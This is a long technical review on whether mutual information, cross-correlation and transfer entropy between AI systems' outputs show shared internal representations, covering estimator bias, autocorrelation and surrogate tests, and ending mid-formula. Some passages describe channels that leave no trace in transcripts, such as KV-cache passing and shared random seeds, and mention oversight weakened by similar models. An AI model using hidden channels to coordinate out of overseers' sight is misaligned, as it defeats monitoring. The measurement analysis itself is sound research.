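# Mutual information and cross-correlation between interacting AI systems as evidence of shared internal representations

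## What mutual information and cross-correlation measure, and what they cannot show alone

Two AI systems that interact, or that merely work from the same instructions, often produce statistically dependent outputs, so an observer who knows what one system wrote can guess what the other wrote better than chance. Mutual information and cross-correlation are the usual measures of this dependence. Mutual information comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and cross-correlation comes from the statistics of time series. Neuroscientists have long used such measures on brain recordings. A high value for a pair of AI systems is not enough on its own to show that they have come to encode the world in similar ways internally.

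Most of the systems discussed here are language models. A language model is a neural network that receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. The network's weights are the numbers set by training, and its hidden state is the vector of internal activations at a given moment. A system's context is everything it receives before it produces an output: instructions, private information and the conversation so far. Its output stream is the sequence of messages or choices it produces over time. The transcript is the log of what the systems openly exchanged.

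### The basic measures

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all values x that the variable can take. Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. Effenberger (2013) gives two standard examples in *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so one yes-or-no question is enough to learn the outcome, and a fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits.

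Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ ( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, interprets mutual information as the extra bits used by a code that wrongly treats two processes as independent. Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent, is the same in both directions, and never exceeds the entropy of either variable.

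Conditional mutual information is the mutual information that remains between two variables once a third is known, averaged over the values of that third variable:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ ( p(x,y|z) / (p(x|z) p(y|z)) )

Cross-correlation at lag k is the ordinary linear correlation between one series and the other series shifted by k steps:

r(k) = average of (a(t) − mean of a) × (b(t+k) − mean of b), divided by the product of the two standard deviations

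Cross-correlation works only on numbers, so an analyst must first convert any text into numbers, and it detects only linear relationships. Mutual information works on any categories and detects any form of dependence, but it needs more data.

### One table, three mechanisms

Suppose that agents A and B each choose between the words "red" and "blue" in each of 100 rounds, with these results:

| | B writes "red" | B writes "blue" |
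|---|---|---|
| A writes "red" | 40 | 10 |
| A writes "blue" | 10 | 40 |

Each agent uses each word in half the rounds, so each stream has an entropy of 1 bit per round. If the agents were independent, each cell would contain about 25 rounds. The mutual information is 0.8 × log₂(0.40/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.10/0.25) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits. If "red" is coded as +1 and "blue" as −1, both series have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the correlation is the average of their product. The product is +1 in 80 rounds and −1 in 20, which gives a correlation of 0.6. An observer who has seen A's word can guess B's correctly 80% of the time instead of 50%.

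Mutual information measures dependence, which is different from agreement. If B swapped its two words in every round, the agents would disagree in 80 of the 100 rounds. The correlation would become −0.6, but the mutual information would stay at 0.278 bits. If both agents wrote "red" in all 100 rounds, they would always agree, but the mutual information would be zero because neither stream would have any uncertainty for the other to reduce.

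At least three mechanisms produce the table of 40, 10, 10 and 40.

B may copy A. A picks one of two words at random. B receives that word, repeats it with probability 0.8, and otherwise writes the other word.

Both agents may instead follow a common cue, without receiving anything from each other. In each round, the same colour word appears in both agents' instructions, "red" half the time and "blue" half the time. Each agent independently follows the cue with probability 0.887. They agree when both follow it or both ignore it, which happens with probability 0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 0.80.

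The remaining mechanism is shared randomness. Suppose each agent in effect tosses a fair coin, but in 60 of the 100 rounds the two samplers use the same random number, and in the other 40 each uses its own. The agents agree in all of the 60 and, by luck, in about half of the 40, for a total of about 80, without any message or informative cue. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) studies the general version. Two parties hold different probability distributions over the same items and share a list of random numbers, one number uᵢ for each item i. Each party picks the item with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that this party gives the item. Each pick is a correct draw from that party's own distribution, and the two picks match far more often than chance. In one of the paper's examples, one party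 gives three items probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the other gives each item 1/3. Independent draws would match a third of the time, but draws using the shared random numbers match two thirds of the time.

Nobody can tell these mechanisms apart from the table, since the table is identical in all three cases and every quantity computed from it must be identical too. More rounds would not help. What does separate them is the extra variable that removes the dependence:

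| Mechanism | Mutual information in the table | Drops to zero once the analyst knows | Where that variable sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| B copies A | 0.278 bits | A's word | In B's context |
| Common cue | 0.278 bits | The cue | In both contexts |
| Partly shared random numbers | 0.278 bits | The shared numbers and the rounds that used them | In neither context |

### Lags and transfer entropy

A lagged correlation alone does not show that A influences B. If B responds to A, B's words should trail A's. Suppose B copies the word A wrote one round earlier, again with probability 0.8. The correlation is then zero at lag zero and 0.6 at lag one. Now suppose instead that A has no effect on B, and the cue reaches A at once and B one round late. The correlation at lag one is again 0.6, with A in the lead.

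Schreiber proposed transfer entropy as a more careful directional measure. It is the amount by which one stream's past improves the prediction of another's next value, beyond what that other stream's own past already provides:

T(A→B) = Σ p(b′,b,a) log₂ ( p(b′|b,a) / p(b′|b) )

Here b′ is B's next output, b is B's past and a is A's past. The formula gives the conditional mutual information between A's past and B's next output, given B's past. Unlike mutual information, it has a direction, because T(A→B) and T(B→A) can differ.

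Schreiber's simulations show why he wanted transfer entropy. He simulated rows of simple numerical systems in which each system influences only its neighbour on one side. In one row, at a coupling strength of about 0.18, the systems settle into a pattern that alternates in time and space. The mutual information between neighbours is then 1 bit, although they neither produce nor exchange information, and the transfer entropy is zero. In another row, influence does pass down the line, but the time-delayed mutual information is consistent with zero in both directions, and only the transfer entropy detects the influence.

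Transfer entropy still cannot distinguish the late-cue case from delayed copying, because T(A→B) is 0.278 bits and T(B→A) is zero in both. Schreiber recommends also conditioning on a common driver when it is known and the computation is feasible. In recordings from a sleeping patient with apnoea, he finds that transfer entropy is higher from heart rate to breathing than in the other direction over a wide range of scales, but he notes that both could be responding to an outside trigger. More generally, *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) describes transfer entropy as a nonlinear relative of the economists' "Granger causality" that measures observed conditional correlation, not direct effect.

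In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty but argue that it should not be called "information flow". In their example, X is a series of fair coin tosses, and Y's next value is 1 if the last values of X and Y differ and 0 if they match. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, all of Y's uncertainty, even though X's past alone predicts nothing about Y. Y's past alone predicts nothing either, but it also provides 1 bit once X's past is known, so the bit cannot be attributed to X alone. James and colleagues explain that conditioning on one source removes the information both sources provide redundantly but adds the information they provide only in combination. A conditional mutual information can therefore be larger than the unconditional one. The same objection applies to directed information, which they call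 essentially a sum of transfer entropies. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, adopts directed information as the natural causal measure for text generation in language models.

In real conversation, unlike in two-word examples, nobody can count how often each possible sentence follows every other one. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use a language model to estimate the probabilities instead. They compute the probability the model assigns to a speaker's next message, then block the model's access to what the other speaker said earlier and compute it again. The difference is their estimate of transfer entropy. In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the estimate averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 bits in the reverse direction, and it was higher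 from persuader to persuadee in 98% of the conversations. These estimates measure how much one speaker's earlier messages help the model predict the other's next message, not what happens in either speaker's mind.

### Three meanings of "shared representation"

Goodall and colleagues begin their paper by saying that participants who communicate successfully end up sharing a representation of what they communicated. Few people would dispute this as a description of humans, but when applied to two neural networks it can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

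"Shared internal representations" can mean that two networks have the same geometry of concepts. Items whose hidden states lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. For example, "cat" is nearer to "dog" than to "lorry" in both, and similar relations hold across many items. This is a property of the trained networks, so a researcher can check it by giving each network the same list of items separately, without the two ever interacting.

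Shared internal representations can mean that the hidden states of two systems vary together over time as the systems interact. The same pair of networks may show this in one episode and not in another. The activations need not look alike. One network might represent a red cue with a single strongly active unit, and the other with a faint pattern over thousands of units.

Mutual information between two systems can also mean that each is predicting the other. In mutual prediction, A's hidden states carry information about B's next action or B's goals, and vice versa. For example, a negotiating program that forecasts a rival's next offer from its past offers has a crude model of the rival, and the forecast can work even if the rival computes its offers in a very different way.

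Output dependence of 0.278 bits could occur with any of these three, or with none of them. Writing down where a language model's outputs come from helps determine how much we can infer from them about each.

### Why similar internals leave no dependence behind

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, describe text generation as a causal model with two functions. One takes the weights and the text so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. The other takes those probabilities and a noise value, and returns a token. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the sampler in the same way: once the random number comes from outside, nothing random remains in the sampler itself. Chain these steps together and a whole output becomes a fixed function of three things, the weights w, the context c and the noise u:

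A = f(w_A, c_A, u_A) and B = g(w_B, c_B, u_B)

We assume that the weights stay fixed throughout the period under study and that the two systems' noise values are independent of each other and of the contexts. We also assume that the outputs are simultaneous, so neither system's output is part of the other's context, and that the analyst knows both contexts in full.

Hold the two contexts at particular values. In A's function only u_A can still vary, and in B's only u_B. These are independent, and functions of independent variables are independent. Therefore

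p(a,b | c_A,c_B) = p(a | c_A) × p(b | c_B), and so I(A;B | C_A,C_B) = 0.

The argument holds for any f and g. The conditional mutual information is zero whether they are two copies of the same network, two networks from one training run, or a language model and a lookup table.

This can seem to clash with the plain fact that similar models give similar answers. It does not. Suppose two near-identical models receive one question and each answers "Paris" with probability 0.95 and "Lyon" otherwise. They agree about 90% of the time, but once the question is fixed, the news that one of them said "Lyon" gives no help in guessing whether the other did. Dependence appears only when an analyst pools many questions without conditioning on them, because the question then acts as a common cause that pushes both answers around together. Similarity of training affects how strongly a shared context drives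 the two outputs in the same direction, and the dependence goes away when the analyst takes that context into account. (If a study pools many different pairs of models, the weights no longer stay fixed and training itself can become a varying common cause.)

If a researcher conditions on both contexts and still finds dependence, either one of the assumptions has failed or the estimate is inaccurate.

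The most interesting possibility is an unlogged channel, which engineers now build on purpose. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), four agents built from one language model work in sequence. The first three pass on their KV cache, the intermediate results a model stores from everything it has processed so far. Only the last agent produces text, so a log of the text would contain its answer but none of the communication that led to it. *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (2025) presents Bridge, a method for generating several answers to one prompt in parallel. A model ordinarily generates each answer independently, but Bridge links their hidden states so that a token in one answer can depend on tokens in the others. Anyone who treated these answers as independent draws would find a dependence with no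 visible source.

Shared randomness leaves no trace in a transcript either. Corvelo Benz and colleagues create it deliberately by running several models from one random seed. As they point out, this changes only how the models' outputs pair up, not each model's own distribution of outputs, so inspecting any one stream alone would reveal nothing. Comparing models this way took up to 75% fewer samples on standard benchmarks, because the common noise makes their scores rise and fall together. Models could also share randomness by accident. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, sets its random seed to 0 by default, according to its *Reproducibility* page. Two agents on separately started copies might therefore draw matching random numbers, though this is an inference and would depend on requests arriving in a matching order. The possibility is reason enough to check the seeds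 before assuming independence.

When two systems sample with common random numbers, their outputs match more often the closer their output probabilities are. Daliri and colleagues show that the chance that two draws match is at least (1 − D)/(1 + D), where D is the total variation distance between the two distributions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap). But the dependence between the outputs exists only because of the shared numbers, and it reflects similarity in output probabilities, which very different networks can have.

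The most mundane explanation, and probably the most common, is that part of the context was omitted, such as a system prompt the researcher never saw, a shared document or a clock reading. In the common-cue example, if the log preserves the cue in only half the rounds, the conditional mutual information is 0.139 bits instead of zero. The full context also depends on the architecture. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes a model that writes several streams at once, each with access to every other stream's tokens at all earlier positions. The independence result can then hold between tokens at the same position, given everything before them, but not between two whole streams given only the opening prompt. Some influences are not normally considered context at all. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces much of the unpredictability of hosted models to server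 load, which determines how many requests the server processes together and so slightly alters the arithmetic for each one. Two agents on one server share its load, so the load could be a common cause, though presumably a weak one, since tiny numerical changes matter only when two candidate tokens are almost tied.

Finite data push estimates of mutual information above zero even for unrelated streams. Researchers can measure this error by computing the same estimate on surrogate data, in which the streams are shuffled or re-paired.

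Conditioning on too much can also mislead, because selecting on a common effect creates dependence between its causes. Effenberger repeats an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: a dead battery and a broken fuel pump are unrelated faults, but among cars that fail to start, learning that the battery is fine makes a broken pump more likely. Similarly, suppose two agents choose "red" or "blue" independently and with equal probability, in a task that counts a match as success. If the researcher analyses only successful rounds, the mutual information between the choices is one bit. The contexts in the independence result must therefore contain only what came before the outputs, and the analyst must not filter rounds by what came after.

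### From outputs back to hidden states

Outputs carry some information about hidden states, and the data processing inequality limits how much. If X affects Z only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Processing Y, randomly or not, cannot add information about X. So when researchers reduce messages to topics or sentiment scores, the mutual information between the scores cannot exceed that between the messages. A positive value is a lower bound on the messages' mutual information, but a zero may only mean that the scoring discarded the dependence.

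Apply the inequality to two systems that each write one word at the same time, with independent sampling and fixed weights. Each context determines a hidden state, and each hidden state, together with private noise, determines a word. The only link between the two sides runs through the contexts, so

I(A;B) ≤ I(H_A;H_B) ≤ I(C_A;C_B),

where H_A and H_B are the hidden states from which the systems draw their words. The left-hand part means that dependent outputs imply dependent hidden states. If the words share 0.278 bits, the hidden states share at least that, and possibly much more: two agents whose hidden states record the cue perfectly, but whose samplers follow it only 88.7% of the time, have hidden states that share a full bit. The right-hand part is easier to overlook. Hidden states can share no more information than the contexts do, so even a direct recording of two networks whose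 activations move in step may show only that they received related inputs.

The implication fails when the two systems share random numbers, because those numbers also link their words. Both hidden states could then be constant from round to round while the words still share 0.278 bits. When the systems take turns, the timing of the measurement also matters. If A picks its word by chance, its hidden state beforehand need not vary, and the dependence between the two hidden states begins only after A's word has entered A's own context.

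Mutual information stays the same when hidden states or words are reversibly relabelled, so the inequality does not show that two networks use a common code. A network that represents "red" with one active unit and a network that represents it with a diffuse pattern can share as many bits as two copies of the same network. Dependent hidden states fit the second of the three meanings of shared representation, activity that varies together in time, but they do not show whether the networks' concepts have the same geometry.

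Mutual information between two systems' outputs does not by itself show whether they share internal representations. If two identical copies of a language model receive unrelated prompts and independent noise, the mutual information between their outputs is zero, even though both networks represent every concept in the same way. Suppose one copy is then replaced with a two-line table that receives each word the remaining model writes and returns "red" for "red" and "blue" for "blue". If the model uses the two words equally often, the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two words. Yet the table has no geometry of concepts to compare with the model's, and the mutual information would be the same if the table swapped the two words.

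## Independent streams that appear coupled

If two streams never interact and have no common cause, the mutual information between them is exactly zero. Researchers can only estimate this value from a limited number of turns, and the estimate can be large. Suppose two programs, A and B, run on separate computers with separate random number generators, receive no messages and follow no common cue. In each of 200 turns, each program writes one of ten equally likely words and produces a number, such as a score for how positive its latest message is. Any coupling an analyst finds between them must come from the method.

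### Too few turns for the table

The simplest estimate of mutual information, the "plug-in" estimate, replaces each probability in the formula with an observed frequency. If two independent streams each use ten equally likely words, there are 100 possible word pairs, and 200 turns produce each pair twice on average. The estimate would be zero if every pair occurred exactly twice. By chance, though, about 13 pairs never occur while others occur five or six times, and this unevenness raises the estimate above zero. Averaging over repeated simulations does not remove the error, because the true value is zero and the plug-in estimate is never negative, so the errors cannot cancel.

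Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of this upward bias. For r categories in one stream, c in the other and N independent turns, it is about

(r − 1)(c − 1) / 2N nats.

For the two programs this gives 81/400 = 0.20 nats, or 0.29 bits, which is more than the 0.278 bits in the "red" and "blue" table, where B copied A's word 80% of the time. That table's own bias is only about 0.007 bits, because it has four cells and 100 rounds. The exact average for the two programs is higher, about 0.34 bits, because the formula leaves out smaller terms that matter when cells hold so few counts.

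A standard test for independence has the same problem. If the streams are independent and the cells of a table with r rows and c columns are well filled, 2N times the estimate in nats follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom. In Bâ's simulations of a two-by-two table, the match is already close at 50 observations. For a ten-by-ten table and 200 turns, the test's 5% threshold is 0.37 bits, barely above the 0.34 bits that independent programs produce on average. The test would therefore wrongly flag independent programs as dependent far more than 5% of the time.

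The Miller-Madow correction adds (m − 1)/2N to each estimated entropy, where m is the number of cells with at least one observation. Mutual information equals the entropy of A plus the entropy of B minus their joint entropy. The joint table has the most occupied cells, so its entropy rises most and the mutual information falls. For the two programs, the correction removes about 0.24 bits and leaves 0.10.

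The Jeffreys correction adds half a count to every cell before computing the frequencies, which makes the table more even. It lowers the average for the two programs from 0.34 to about 0.19 bits. It can also understate real dependence. If B repeated A's word every time and each word came up 20 times, the mutual information would be 3.32 bits, but the correction would reduce the estimate to 2.07.

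The best correction depends on how word frequencies are distributed. Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, compared nine entropy estimators on simulated data with 1,000 categories and 10 to 10,000 observations. Adding half a count worked very well when the probabilities were fairly even, less well when they followed a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, and failed completely when a few categories held nearly all the probability. Miller-Madow was among the worst methods in three of the four scenarios.

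No correction makes a mutual information estimate reliable when almost every cell in the table holds a single observation. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) estimates the mutual information between an input's label and the pattern of active units that the input produces in a neural network. Where there were more than 0.3 distinct patterns per input, the Miller-Madow correction gave an average estimate of −1.15 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Where there were more than 0.9, three other corrections left the estimate near its maximum regardless of what the network had learned. The uncorrected estimates also varied less between training runs in the badly sampled cases (by 0.025 bits, compared with 0.148 in the well-sampled ones), so consistency between runs did not show that an estimate was accurate.

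Conversations easily reach this extreme. If neither program repeated a message in 200 turns, an analyst who treated each distinct message as a category would estimate log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits of mutual information, whatever the messages were. Transfer entropy requires even more data, since with ten words its table has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells. The plug-in transfer entropy between the two programs would average well over one bit.

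Researchers can avoid the problem by collecting more data or by using fewer categories. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses so many samples relative to its number of categories that the bias is very small. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, had only 25 turns in each of eight conversations between language models, so they pooled the conversations and grouped the messages into two or three clusters.

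### Streams that change slowly

All these formulas assume that each turn is an independent observation. Successive messages are rarely independent, because a language model's earlier messages are part of the context for its next one, and topics and moods persist.

In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule found a correlation of about 0.95 between the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England and the national death rate, both of which fell over several decades. He called such results "nonsense-correlations". *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) recounts that he refused to invent an indirect causal link and attributed the problem to his data not being random series. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed that regression has the same flaw. They simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step, and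 most pairs showed a significant relationship under standard tests.

The correlation between two independent random walks does not settle towards zero as the walks get longer, so using longer walks does not help. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) shows that distance correlation, which like mutual information also detects nonlinear dependence, stays spuriously high too. The usual remedy is to analyse the changes from one turn to the next, which are independent in a random walk.

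Many streams drift less freely than a random walk. Let each program's score follow

x(t) = 0.9 × x(t − 1) + fresh noise.

This is a first-order autoregressive series with a coefficient of 0.9, so a high score tends to stay high for many turns. If A and B both happen to have a high spell in the middle of the run, their scores agree for dozens of turns because of one coincidence.

The statistician M. S. Bartlett worked out how much this matters. The variance of the correlation between two independent series grows by a factor of

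1 + 2 × Σ ρ_A(k) ρ_B(k),

where ρ(k) is a series' correlation with itself k turns earlier and the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Here both autocorrelations are 0.9ᵏ, their product is 0.81ᵏ, and the factor is 1.81/0.19 ≈ 9.5. The 200 turns therefore carry about as much information as 200/9.5 ≈ 21 independent observations. The 5% threshold for a correlation is roughly 1.96/√N, so it rises from 0.14 to 0.43. An analyst who used 0.14 would find "significant" coupling in about half of all independent pairs.

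Mutual information has the same problem, because for normally distributed variables it equals −½ log₂(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. The corresponding threshold rises from about 0.014 to 0.15 bits. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) uses the effective sample size to build tests for mutual information and Granger causality between autocorrelated series.

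Collecting more turns does work here, unlike with random walks. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes that the correlation between two independent autoregressive series approaches a normal distribution centred on zero as the series lengthen. Bartlett's factor depends on the product of the two autocorrelations, so it falls to one if either series has none. An analyst can therefore remove the autocorrelation from A alone, by predicting each of A's scores from A's own past and subtracting the prediction, and then correlate the remainder with B.

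### Long messages and high-dimensional data

Real messages are too varied to count, so researchers often use a model to convert each one into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Estimating mutual information between embeddings requires methods other than counting.

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, proposed the standard estimator based on nearest neighbours. It treats each turn as a point made up of A's numbers and B's numbers, and works as follows:

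1. For each turn, find the k turns most similar to it, where the distance between two turns is the larger of the distance between A's messages and the distance between B's. Note the distance to the k-th of these.
2. Count the turns in which A's message alone is closer than that distance (n_A), and do the same for B's (n_B).
3. Average over all turns and compute I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_B + 1)].

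The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If the streams are independent, turns that are similar on A's side need not be similar on B's, so the counts are large and the terms nearly cancel. If they are coupled, turns that are similar on one side tend to be similar on the other, so the counts are smaller and the estimate is higher. Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimate averaged zero for every independent distribution they tried, but they had no proof that it always does.

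Their result assumes independent turns. In a slowly changing conversation, a turn's nearest neighbours are often the turns just before and after it, for both A and B, which can make the streams appear coupled. Exact repetitions, such as two agents that keep writing "Agreed", are a separate problem because they put points at zero distance from each other. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses the same estimator, warns that duplicates can significantly bias the estimator and suggests adding a little noise.

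High dimension weakens the method's guarantees. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) reports a bound on the bias that shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(d_A + d_B)), where N is the number of turns and d_A and d_B are the number of dimensions on each side. With one number per message, halving the bound takes four times as many turns. With 384 numbers per message, a common size for small embedding models, it takes 2⁷⁶⁸ times as many. The bound is useless at that size, although the actual error may be much smaller than this worst case.

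Neural estimators replace distances with a trained network. MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, trains a network f to give high scores to real pairs of messages and low scores to mismatched pairs. Its estimate is

average of f over real pairs − ln( average of exp(f) over mismatched pairs ).

This estimate can never exceed the mutual information when it is computed with the true averages, but it can when it is computed from 200 real pairs. A flexible network can memorise the real pairs, scoring each of them 50 and every mismatched pair in the sample zero. The estimate is then 50 nats, even for two programs that never interacted. Testing the network on new pairs exposes the memorisation. InfoNCE, the measure used in contrastive predictive coding, trains a network to pick the true partner of a message out of N candidates. Its estimate is ln N minus the network's average loss, so it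 cannot exceed ln N. DINE, a more recent estimator for directed information, trains recurrent networks to predict one stream with and without the other's past. Its estimate is the difference between two lower bounds, which is itself neither an upper nor a lower bound.

All such methods share a limit that better networks cannot remove. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) covers any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N independent samples and is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. It proves that when N is at least 50, the bound will be no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96. This result contradicted a published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples, and the paper identifies the error in that proof.

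The argument resembles the birthday problem. A sample of 200 different messages could have come from an unlimited supply of possible messages or from a fixed list of several million, and it would look the same either way. The entropy of a choice from the fixed list is modest, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A method that must be right in both cases therefore cannot report a value larger than that entropy.

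For 200 turns the ceiling is 15.6 nats, or 22.5 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion turns. Long messages can easily share that much. At the rate Goodall and colleagues estimated for persuaders, a 100-token reply would share 170 bits, but this figure assumes that their language model predicts text well. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose a similar approach, which estimates two entropies with predictive models and subtracts one from the other. They state that the difference is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound. For example, it can be positive for unrelated texts if the model predicts badly when part of a conversation is missing.

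Any large estimate of mutual information between text embeddings therefore depends on assumptions about the data or the model. This limits how well researchers can measure the amount of dependence between two streams, but they can still show that some exists by finding a value higher than unrelated streams would produce.

### Surrogate data

Researchers can test for coupling by comparing the real pair of streams with surrogate data. They compute mutual information or cross-correlation on the real pair and on many artificial pairs with the coupling removed. With S surrogates, the p-value is (1 + the number that match or exceed the real value) / (1 + S). If 9 out of 999 do, p is 0.01. Estimator bias affects the real and artificial pairs alike, so it largely cancels out. The result depends on how the researchers build the surrogates.

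Shuffling leaves A's stream alone and puts B's turns in random order. For the ten-word programs, shuffled pairs average about 0.34 bits, the same as the original pair, so the apparent coupling disappears. For the slowly changing scores, shuffling gives a threshold of about 0.14, but the correct threshold is 0.43. A restricted form of shuffling works better for conditional measures. Hafez and colleagues measured how much a message reduces uncertainty about the other side's next message once that side's previous message is known. They shuffled messages only among turns where the previous message fell in the same cluster. In simulations without coupling and with at least 40 turn-to-turn transitions, this gave false positives 4.5% of the time, against a target of 5%. Unrestricted shuffling averaged 5.4% and reached 8.5% at worst.

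A circular shift moves B's whole stream forward by a random number of turns and wraps the end round to the beginning. This preserves B's slow rises and falls, except at the join. The method needs long records. In simulations by Hafez and colleagues, its false-positive rate was 6.4% with 39 transitions but 22% with 23, probably because the shorter record allowed too few different shifts. The researchers required shifts of at least ten places. If that minimum applies in both directions around the loop, a record of 23 transitions allows only four shifts, and the real value will exceed all four shifted values by chance one time in five, even when the streams are independent.

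Phase randomisation works only on numbers. The researcher uses a Fourier transform to split B's series into sine waves, keeps the height of each wave, gives each a random starting point and adds them up. This can produce thousands of surrogates from a short record, all with B's autocorrelation. But the surrogates vary smoothly, with values that follow a bell-shaped distribution, so they lose any sudden bursts in B's series, such as jumps in a score whenever an error message appears.

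Re-pairing uses several runs of the same task and matches A's stream from one run with B's stream from another, turn by turn. If both agents always start politely and end with a summary, the re-paired streams show the same pattern, so the researcher can discount it. Eight runs give 56 mismatched pairs, but these are not independent because each stream appears in seven of them.

| Method | Preserves | Destroys | False explanation it leaves standing |
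|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | How often B uses each word | B's order in time | Autocorrelation |
| Circular shift | B's word frequencies and nearly all its autocorrelation | The alignment of the two streams | Trends that run through the whole conversation |
| Phase randomisation | B's autocorrelation, mean and variance | The alignment, and any bursts or skew | Trends, and unusual patterns within B alone |
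| Re-pairing across runs | Everything within each stream, and whatever is the same in every run | Everything specific to one run | A cue, document or random seed that differs between runs but that both partners receive |

Shuffling, shifting and phase randomisation also destroy the effect of any shared cue that changes from turn to turn. A measured value that exceeds those from the surrogates may therefore come from a shared cue rather than from interaction. Re-pairing controls for cues that follow the same schedule in every run, but none of the four methods can distinguish influence between two partners from a cue that only those two received.

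Researchers can also substitute messages within a run. Hafez and colleagues replaced each message with one from a nearby turn in the same conversation, using only turns where the previous message belonged to the same cluster. Their measure fell by a median of 92% across a set of conversations, some between language models and some between a person and language models. This is good evidence that the measure depends on which message appears at which turn, not just on the general style of the conversation. They note that the clusters are coarse, so finer differences in topic could account for some of the drop.

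### Searching many lags, layers and pairs

A valid test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when the streams are independent, and studies of interacting systems often run thousands of tests. Checking a cross-correlation at every lag from −10 to +10 takes 21 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²¹ = 66%. Neighbouring lags usually give similar results, so the true figure is lower. Comparing every layer of one 32-layer network with every layer of another at all 21 lags takes 21,504 tests, and about 1,075 of them would be "significant" even if the networks had never interacted.

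The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it requires many surrogates. With S surrogates, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + S), so passing the corrected threshold takes at least 419 surrogates for 21 lags and about 430,000 for the full search of layers and lags.

In a method that needs less computation, the researcher repeats the whole search on each surrogate, records only the highest value, and compares the highest value in the real data with these maxima. This accounts for the size of the search and the similarity between neighbouring lags and layers, and 999 surrogates are enough. Each surrogate must rearrange all of B's layers in the same way to preserve the relationships among them. The search must also include every choice made after looking at the results, such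 as the number of clusters or the embedding model. Otherwise, the researcher should make those choices on some of the runs and test them on the rest.

A large set of tests can be informative as a group even without a correction for multiple tests. Hafez and colleagues tested each speaker at the 5% level in 2,171 games between pairs of people, without such a correction. Chance alone would produce about 109 positive results per speaker position. They found 784 for the first speakers and 620 for the second, far too many for chance alone to explain. But chance could still account for about one in six of those 620, and the tests do not show which ones.

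## Models that agree because they were trained alike

Two language models that answer the same questions separately produce statistically dependent outputs even though they never interact, which makes them a harder case than two random programs. Suppose each model picks the right option on 80% of four-option questions, their errors are independent, and the correct letter is equally often A, B, C or D. One model's answer then gives 0.52 bits of information about the other's, almost twice the 0.278 bits in the example where B copied A's word. The question is a common cause of both answers, as the colour cue was. A researcher who wants to show that two models influence each other must therefore find more dependence than the same two models produce when they do the task separately.

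### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Accurate models agree often because both are often right. In the example, both models are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions. Both are wrong on 4%, and they then pick the same one of three wrong options a third of the time, which adds 1.3%. They therefore agree on 65.3% of questions even though their errors have nothing in common. If two such models in fact agree on 75%, the excess is 9.7 percentage points out of a possible 34.7, and the chance-corrected score is

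(0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28.

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend this calculation to the probabilities that models assign to each option. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), has three parts:

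observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

expected agreement = p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

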